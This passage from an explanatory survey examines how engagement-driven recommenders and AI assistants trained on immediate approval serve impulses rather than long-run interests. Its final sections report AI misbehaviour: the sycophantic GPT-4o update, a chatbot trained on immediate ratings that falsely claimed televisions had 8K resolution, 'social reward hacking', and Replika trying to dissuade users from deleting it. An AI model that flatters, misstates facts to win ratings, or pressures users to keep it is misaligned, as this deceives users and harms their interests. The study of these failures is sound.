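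Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data of this kind can identify both effects, and so tell which content a user finds useful and which merely compulsive. This works only if the two effects fade at different rates, the sessions are varied enough, and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A feed that reacts to recent behavior would violate the last condition. In simulations, recommending by the inferred utility gave users nearly all the utility available, while recommending by engagement gave them much less once impulse and utility conflicted even slightly.

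These tests used simulated users and gave the algorithm a great deal of data. One experiment used more than a million sessions from a single user, which would take someone who visits ten times a day about 280 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of what the user found useful and what they found compulsive were very poor.

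The more basic difficulty is that the data can distinguish a fast effect from a slow one without showing that the slow one is utility. If a compulsive habit brings someone back for months, the algorithm will count it as a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. The algorithm can also miss a real benefit, since someone who gets a clear answer to a tax question may have no reason to return for a year.

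They defend the assumption by citing evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful. Public evidence for this is thin. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that at least one of their models predicting users' survey answers was correlated with long-term retention. Other models were not, and the result depended on the wording of the survey and the definition of retention.

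Some companies already optimize for return visits without trying to separate the two effects. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that predicts the number of days, out of the next 60, on which someone will return to a podcast or playlist. The recommender is based on the hypothesis that recurring listening habits contribute to satisfaction, so it would count a compulsive habit as a success.

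In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest system that rewards recommendations that lead people to save images or explore related ones, and penalizes images that people open for less than a second. This filters out some shallow browsing, and in live experiments it increased engagement and retention. But the researchers also treat quick returns as a good sign. They found that the median return time was about 2.7 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted longer than 20 minutes than for others. Under Agarwal and colleagues' assumptions, returns within hours are the most likely to reflect impulse. The comparison also doesn't show that long sessions cause quick returns, since keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

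### Comparing ratings with choices

Another approach is to ask people to rate something after they have watched it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user really gets out of it, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the key assumption is that enrichment carries more weight in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate.

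Suppose someone gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75 when choosing, but reverses these weights when rating. The table applies both sets of weights to three videos on a platform and two things the person might do instead.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic film | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
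| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Scrolling on another app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Studying | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The person picks the available option with the highest choice score. A recommender that learns from clicks will offer cat videos, and one that learns from ratings will offer the epic film. But if the person can scroll instead, they will ignore the film and do that, which gives them nothing. The science show would give them 6, because it is tempting enough for them to choose it over scrolling. One of the paper's authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

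If the person would otherwise study, recommending the science show does harm, because they will pick the show, worth 6, over studying, worth 9. The platform should then recommend nothing, or recommend the epic film, which the person will turn down and study instead. Adding a recommendation can also do harm. If the platform offers cat videos alongside the science show, the person picks the cat videos and gets 1 instead of 6.

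Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, accounting for the chance that the user does something else. The proof assumes that the platform knows every value in the table but not which alternative the user currently has. In simulations where the platform's content was better for people than the alternatives, even recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings, because it kept people away from something worse.

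A real platform has to estimate these values. If it knows the weights, it can calculate from a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 3 that cat videos have an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 9. If the weights were the same for choices and ratings, the two scores would be identical and the platform could learn nothing from comparing them.

A smaller mistake about ratings can also cause harm. Suppose people rate in a hurry and give enrichment a weight of only 0.35, but the platform still assumes 0.75. It will then estimate the enrichment of the cat videos at 5.8 and that of the epic film at 4, so a system designed to resist temptation would rank the cat videos as more worthwhile.

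Ratings have other weaknesses. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites research showing that people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and that seeing a predicted rating shifts their own rating toward it. Averaging ratings reduces the inconsistency but not the shift toward the prediction. People also mostly rate what they chose to watch, so a platform will have few ratings for worthy films that few people pick.

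The method also requires an estimate of how worthwhile people's alternatives are on average, which Anwar and colleagues suggest getting from short surveys. If the estimate is based on scrolling when a student would otherwise be preparing for an exam, the platform will recommend the science show and keep them from studying. The model suits services like Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

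The paper's test on real data used ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site. The proposed method beat recommenders based on ratings or clicks alone, but MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people turned down. Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices, assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, and treated their model's estimates as the truth when they compared the recommenders. The result therefore shows that the method works if the model is right, but not that people behave as the model assumes.

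### Leaving the steering to the user

Users can also try to train the algorithm themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) examines how far ahead they would have to plan. In this model, a user's reflective system determines whether they engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive system determines for how long. The algorithm maximizes engagement, but it also estimates what type of user it is serving.

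In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music while they work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep them listening longer, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement tends to play those. The user can refuse a song, which gives the algorithm information about what kind of user they are, but then they miss the enjoyment of hearing it.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 units to them and the singer 8. In the simplest case, a single refusal is enough to switch the algorithm to calm music. The user gives up 8 units now and gains 2 units on every later recommendation. If they discount each step by δ, refusing is worthwhile when δ is above 8/10. In general, with R for the reward from the preferred content and r for the reward from the tempting content, the user's planning horizon, 1/(1 − δ), must be longer than

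R/(R − r).

The threshold here is a horizon of 5 recommendations. It would be 2 if the singer were worth 5 units, and 20 if the singer were worth 9.5. Users with shorter horizons accept whatever the algorithm plays. The threshold applies when most other users like the tempting content. If enough people share the user's taste, the algorithm can offer calm music from the start.

Shirali's users discount exponentially, but present bias would make steering harder. For a naive user with β = 0.5 and δ close to 1, refusing now means giving up 8 units for calm music at the next step, which is worth 10 but feels like 5. Listening now and refusing next time always looks better, so the user procrastinates forever, however much they care about the distant future. In this example, a naive user refuses only if β is above 0.8.

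A button for showing disinterest can help, even though pressing it is slightly annoying. The effort shows that the user means it, so they can still enjoy some of the singer's songs instead of giving them all up to send the message. If people listen to calm music half as long as to the singer, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. For the naive user, the required β falls from 0.8 to about 0.71.

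The button helps least with the most compulsive content. If the singer held people's attention ten times as long as calm music, even a button that took half a unit of effort would reduce the horizon only from 5 to 4.85. Playing the singer would increase engagement so much that the user would still have to refuse nearly every time.

Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm takes their strategy into account. If the algorithm doesn't respond to refusals or the button, users give up enjoyment without gaining anything. If users misjudge what is good for them, they may steer the algorithm toward the wrong content.

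People do at least try to steer their recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterward, nearly half said they adapted their behavior on the platforms they normally used. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. The experiment shows that people respond to what they believe about an algorithm, but it doesn't show that they plan far enough ahead or get better recommendations as a result.

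Steering also complicates the other remedies. A user who skips a guilty pleasure to keep it out of their feed makes it look less tempting than it is. A platform that compared ratings with choices might then recommend it as harmless, and the user would have to resist it again.

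## Experiments on social media use and on alternatives to engagement ranking

In these models, people often stay on an app longer than they would have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much longer. In the spring of 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

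### A payment and a limit

The researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the next three. The lasting reduction is evidence of habit, meaning that using an app today makes people want to use it more later.

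In a separate random draw, 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people were setting them for their future selves. When the time ran out, some participants could extend it at once, some had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 89% set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the phone.

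A person with no self-control problem has little reason to set such a limit. People also accept commitments for other reasons, as with the gym contracts discussed earlier, but that explanation is less convincing here because participants kept their limits for weeks, and those who set stricter ones also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. They were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Participants also seemed slightly naive. Those without the payment or the tool underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, although the researchers had just told them how much they had been using the apps.

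### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They didn't measure this directly but calculated it from a model. In a simplified form, a person's daily use in hours is

x = a + hS + (T − p)/b.

S is the habit that past use has built up, and p is the payment for each hour given up. T is temptation, the extra value in dollars that an hour of use has only at the moment of choice, and it has much the same effect as a β below 1. The number b is how quickly each further hour loses value, h is the strength of habit, and a covers everything else. After each three-week period, a fraction r of S + x carries over as the new habit.

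The payment changes p without changing T, so any effect that outlasts it must come from S. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so b is 2.50/(56/60), or 2.68. The limits, by assumption, reduce T to zero. They reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so T is 2.68 × 24.3/60, or $1.09 an hour.

Habit magnifies this effect. Using the apps one minute less in one period reduces use by 0.34 minutes in the next (19/56), and by about 0.49 minutes over all later periods. Those later reductions weaken the habit further, so the total is 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …, or about 1.96. Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, or 31% of 153 minutes.

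About half of the 31% is therefore a measured effect, and the other half is a prediction about what would happen if people kept using less. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this prediction. According to the model, the limits should have worked better as people's habits weakened, with their effect growing from 24 minutes to about 41 by the last three weeks. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that habit may respond differently to payments and limits, or that people may have become less motivated to use the limits.

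Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The model assumes the limits removed all temptation, although many participants could extend them. If the limits removed only half of it, T would be twice as large. Most of the researchers' alternative estimates are higher than 31%, including one that weights the sample to resemble American adults more closely. The 16% reduction is more reliable, but it measures the effect of one tool on volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting their limits.

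The effect of a limit also isn't a pure measure of present bias, because a limit interrupts absentminded scrolling as well as giving in to temptation. Participants correctly predicted that being paid to use less would reduce their use even after the payment ended, so they understood that habits carry over. But in the ten days before the payment began, they reduced their use by only about 2 minutes a day, when a fully farsighted person in the model would have cut 16 minutes to make the paid weeks easier. A learner that inferred people's beliefs from this behavior would wrongly conclude that they didn't know about the habit.

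In their policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeat the 31% estimate and emphasize how much people differ. They attribute less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that apps have changed since 2020, especially with the growth of short videos, and that they have no data on people under 18. Among other changes, they propose that apps prompt people to set limits, or start with default limits that people can change.

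### Recommending what people ideally want

Limits reduce the time people spend on a feed but don't change what is in it. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested changing the recommendations themselves. They first showed 52 posts of news articles to 898 people, and asked them how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that could predict both preferences for a new person from that person's reactions to 42 of the posts.

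In the main experiment, the researchers recommended one of the remaining ten articles to each of 6,488 new participants. They chose the article using the person's predicted actual preferences, using their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The table compares the first two methods for the 2,504 people for whom those methods recommended different articles. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

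| Response | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service. But nearly a quarter fewer chose to read the article, which is a large loss for a company that depends on clicks. This matters for users too, because the experiment made everyone read the recommended article even if they had turned it down. On a real platform, they might read something worse instead, like the person who ignored the epic film.

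The results also don't show that present bias caused the difference between the two preferences. Participants answered both questions about the same article at the same time, so the gap is closer to Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Some people may have rated the finance article as time well spent because they thought they ought to. They also enjoyed it less, and even a recommender that served the long-run self would have to count that lower enjoyment against the article.

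### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's live recommender in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

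Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but when the tweets were political, they rated its choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest tweets. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore seems to have been a tolerable guide to what users wanted from the feed as a whole, but a poor guide to what they wanted from political tweets.

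Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side, while hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. The Facebook audit described at the start found that people valued posts from other ethnic and religious groups more than their clicks suggested. But in politics, people seem to prefer their own side even when they stop to think, so correcting for impulse won't remove that preference. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the user's own side.

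Nobody used the simulated feed, and it drew on only about 20 tweets per person. Users also rated the tweets right after reading them, so their answers may still reflect a momentary reaction. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) raises another problem with such surveys: people often can't explain their own preferences. It recommends combining their answers with other signals, such as what they search for and how quickly they interact with a post.

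### Letting users choose the algorithm

A platform could also let people choose between several recommenders, but people would need to be able to tell which one serves them best. Schleef (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, using lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10 in place of products. Schleef first measured each participant's attitude to risk, then had them choose from lists of lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how well they suited the participant, while the other also favored those that were cheap for the platform to provide.

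Participants tended to pick lotteries from the top of the list, and they chose ones with lower expected prizes when the second algorithm ordered the list. After ten rounds with each algorithm, they could pay to raise their chance of getting a particular one for the last ten rounds. On average they were willing to pay something for the better algorithm, but those who stood to gain more from it weren't willing to pay much more.

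This experiment involved a conflict between the user and the platform, but no temptation. Present bias could make the choice even harder, because someone who is bored tonight may switch to the more tempting feed. Delaying the switch until the next day, as with the time limits in the 2020 experiment, would reduce this problem.

### What platforms use instead of clicks

Surveys are the most direct alternative to clicks, but most users rarely answer them. Return visits are easier to record but come too late to show which recommendation brought someone back. In the Pinterest study, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for actions during a visit that predict whether people will return.

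The researchers started with people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. At first, clicking on many images seemed to predict this change. But once the researchers accounted for how many images each person had seen and how that person usually behaved, more clicking predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Saving images and exploring related ones still predicted a higher chance.

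Pinterest then changed its ranking to reward these deeper actions and tested the new version on live traffic. One such change increased the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. Pinterest also penalized images that people close almost immediately. A one-second cutoff for everyone improved overall results at first, but less frequent users later became less engaged and less likely to return. A half-second cutoff worked better for those users.

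The main measures of success were time spent, the number of active users, and the number of visits with at least one action such as a save or a search. None of these shows whether people were glad they had visited. In the test of the revised penalty, people hid and reported fewer images, which hints that they liked the images more.

Return visits can also reflect habit, as the payment experiment shows. Suppose a new feed makes people spend 10 more minutes a day on an app for three weeks, entirely through temptation. By Allcott and colleagues' estimates, habit alone would add about 3.4 minutes a day over the next three weeks, even if the company restored the old feed. A platform that judged changes by later use would count the new feed as a success and a tool that helped people cut down as a failure.

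Later use is some evidence of what people want, since participants in Khambatta's study said they were more likely to return to the service that followed their ideal preferences. To interpret later use, a platform could also look at the limits people set for themselves. If people come back more often but set stricter limits, they probably don't want the extra visits.

### Overuse and harm

Someone can use an app more than they planned and still lose little. In the model, the first excess minute is almost worth having, and the last falls short of being worth having by $1.09 an hour. With 24.3 excess minutes a day, the loss is ½ × (24.3/60) × $1.09, or about $0.22 a day. That comes to $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would have given up for the limits.

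Extended to 254 million American users, this is about $20 billion a year. The 2026 brief compares it with estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People could therefore overuse social media a lot and still be better off with it than without it. However, the calculation leaves out any harm or benefit that builds up over years.

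The direct evidence on well-being suggests small effects. The payment improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits improved it by 0.04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People reported better concentration and less distraction, but neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. These results cover at most six weeks of reduced use by adults, so they can't rule out larger effects over longer periods or among children.

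Social media can also harm people who have no present bias, in ways that a time limit wouldn't fix. A teenager might spend only as long on an app as they had planned and still see posts that encourage an eating disorder. Other people would prefer that nobody used the app, but stay because all their friends are on it.

### Courts and regulators

Recent American lawsuits have mostly concerned harm to young people. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

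In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. It also agreed to cap the time that children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, and to stop sending them notifications during school hours (Newsday, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). In October, it settled another case mid-trial with a teenager who said the apps' addictive design had harmed her mental health (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

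None of these cases measured present bias. The cap in Meta's settlement isn't a commitment device, because the children don't choose it. Under a test that Allcott and colleagues propose, a feature is addictive if people use it when it is there but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would also choose it in advance. A platform could apply this test to autoplay by asking people today whether they want it on tomorrow.

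## Assistants trained on approval given in the moment

Developers train chatbots partly on people's immediate reactions to replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies as soon as they have read them, and some developers also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. People usually give these ratings before anyone has acted on the reply. For example, they might rate a laptop recommendation before the laptop arrives.

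### Missing a loss and discounting it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their business plan is any good. Praise gives them 2 units of pleasure now, but they then invest in the plan and lose 5 units later. Criticism takes away 1 unit now and prevents the later loss. In total, praise is worth −3 and criticism −1, so criticism is the better reply.

Two kinds of user would still rate praise higher. One has no present bias but doesn't expect the loss, perhaps because the praise was convincing. The other expects the loss but has β = 0.5, so praise feels worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The table shows which reply each prefers, listing the value of praise first.

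| User | Rating on the spot | Rating after an accurate forecast | Choosing a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the loss, β = 1 | Praise (+2 against −1) | Criticism (−3 against −1) | Praise (+2 against −1) |
| Foresees the loss, β = 0.5 | Praise (−0.5 against −1) | Praise (−0.5 against −1) | Criticism (−1.5 against −0.5) |

Only the user with β = 0.5 is time-inconsistent. Letting people choose in advance how frank the chatbot should be helps this user but not the other, while a forecast helps only the other. Ratings collected after the money is gone would favor criticism in both cases, but they would come months late, and later selves have biases too.

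Many ratings come from paid raters who judge replies to other people's questions. These raters don't enjoy the praise in a reply or bear any later loss from it, so their mistakes are more likely to come from limited foresight than from present bias. Present bias is a bigger worry when users rate replies to their own questions.

### Rating after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested showing raters a forecast before they rate a chatbot. After a user has talked to the chatbot and made a decision, another language model simulates what happens next. The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making a product sound better than it is.

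The test tasks were shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each, the chatbot could see eight features of three options, and a simulated user had to ask about them. The user needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an option without the feature scored −1. If the user bought an option with the feature, the score was the lowest price among the options that had it, divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

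Language models also served as the raters. For the shopping task, Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 comparisons. With immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71, so at least 71% of users must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. When the rater learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating, satisfaction was 0.41, but the purchase score rose to 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

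Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in these two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

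A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. The trial shows how false information distorts ratings, but it can't show the effect of temptation because the participants were shopping to meet an assigned requirement and had nothing of their own at stake.

The paper's theory has the same limit. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater's verdicts approach those of someone who can see the whole future as the simulation gets longer. After N steps, the unseen part of the future can change a comparison by at most

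γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 1.1 units after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the rater discounts exponentially, so it doesn't cover a rater with β below 1.

### Asking the same users again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting users' judgments as real consequences unfold. Their browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating after a conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping. When the user later opens a related email, such as a booking confirmation, BITE asks whether they would change the rating.

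In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. In 40 cases they changed their rating of how much they trusted the reply, and in 32 of those they lowered it. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), which could easily be chance given the number of measures and the small number of people.

The paper cites time-inconsistent preferences as a reason to ask twice, but participants mostly said they changed their ratings because of what they had found out. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it no longer applied. This was a failure of foresight, and the outdated answer would also have misled someone with time-consistent preferences. BITE also only collects ratings, so the trial doesn't show whether training on them would produce a better assistant.

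### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small group of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions.

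In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up data did alone. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of such data risky.

Users may have liked the flattery because they believed it, or they may have enjoyed it despite knowing better. A study published in *Science* in March 2026 points to the first explanation. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that one conversation with a flattering chatbot, in an experiment with 2,405 people, made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

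*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with an agreeable chatbot, a challenging one or an unmodified popular one. People liked the agreeable chatbot more, but those who used the challenging one felt that they had learned more. People can apparently notice the benefit of a challenge and still enjoy it less. But each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody had to choose between immediate pleasure and learning.

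After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block releases over behavior problems even when users' ratings looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it had also changed how it used feedback and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It planned to have ChatGPT help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, instead of giving an answer.

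OpenAI also treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people in the *Science* study wanted to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so this measure could reward flattery too. The problem doesn't seem confined to one update, because in Hall and Hart's experiment, published in October 2026, the unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

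Making a chatbot less agreeable may be fairly easy. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee mentions, a single instruction not to just agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. Getting users to choose such a setting may be harder. Based on the business-plan example, it may help to ask them before they need the advice.

### The discount rate in an assistant's advice

Advice about saving or studying depends on how much weight it gives to the future, even if the assistant never mentions a discount rate. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models lists of choices between a small sum soon and a slightly larger one later. They calculated each model's discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95, from the point where the model switched to choosing the later sum. They then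 repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted by close to the maximum of 0.33. Most of the others didn't shift clearly, and some, including GPT-4o, tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. This may reflect confusion more than a fixed preference. The models had to answer with a single number, and the two that shifted most were the only ones the paper lists as having reasoning ability. Newer assistants commonly reason before they answer, so they may be easier to shift than most of these 12.

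Such a shift could reverse a recommendation. If the discount factors apply to a four-week delay, a factor of 0.95 makes $110 in four weeks worth $104.50 now, so the model would choose it over $100 now. A factor of 0.62 makes it worth $68.20, so the model would choose the $100. The researchers asked the models to choose for themselves, and advice to a user might differ. They also estimated only one discount factor per model, which can't separate present bias from ordinary impatience. Still, if advice shifts as easily as these choices did, a user with a craving could change it with one sentence, and a company could change it through instructions the user never sees.

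### Holding a user to a stated intention

An assistant could instead take its goal from the user's own plan. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one that asks what the user intends to do at the start of a computer session, then checks the screen every two seconds. It never blocks anything, but if the user seems to have been off task for four seconds, a pop-up politely suggests returning to the task and reappears every 30 seconds until they do.

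The assistant can take context into account, unlike an ordinary website blocker. One interviewee had to switch off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time. The assistant can accept a lecture on YouTube but object to an unrelated video. If the user says they intend to rest, it can treat work messages as the distraction.

In a three-week trial, 22 students and job seekers each spent one week with the assistant, one with a simple program that showed their intention every 25 minutes, and one with a program that only recorded their activity. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder, a difference of about 3 minutes in an average session. They also rated their activity as slightly closer to their intentions with the assistant (4.44 against 4.23 out of 5). A language model judged whether people were off task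 by the same method it used to trigger the alerts, so part of the improvement could come from people learning what set the alerts off. Participants found the assistant more disruptive than the simple reminder, and one turned it off when dealing with payments.

A pop-up reminder can interrupt absentminded scrolling, but a present-biased user may already know they are off task. If they are strongly tempted by a video, they will keep watching unless the pop-ups are annoying enough to outweigh its appeal.

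Blocking the video would stop them, but a mistaken block could keep them from doing their work, while they can ignore a mistaken pop-up. In the trial, users marked 50 of the 161 notifications they gave feedback on as incorrect.

### When the assistant changes its user

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma between present and future selves. Kirk and colleagues ask whether an assistant should give people what they want now or challenge them if that would benefit them in the long run, and how much present well-being should count against later well-being. An assistant that writes a student's essay gives the help the student wants today, but the student may never learn to write one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that assistants could deliberately make some help harder to get, so that people keep their skills. They would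 also let an assistant use evidence and sound arguments to try to change a user's behavior, if the user wants this.

But the business-plan owner with β = 0.5 wants criticism when asked a week ahead and praise when asked on the day, so the developer still has to decide which answer counts.

Kirk and colleagues also raise a problem for remedies that rely on later judgment. Someone who talks to an assistant for months may become attached to it, which can change both what they want and how they judge the assistant. The researchers call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Replika, a companion chatbot, has tried to talk users out of deleting the app. A user who stays and rates the companion highly a year later may have benefited from it or become dependent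 on it, and the rating alone can't show which.

Randomized trials that follow people over time can help distinguish these cases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials in which researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. The paper treats liking the AI and wanting it as separate responses that can change differently with repeated use. Someone may therefore keep wanting to talk to a companion they no longer enjoy.
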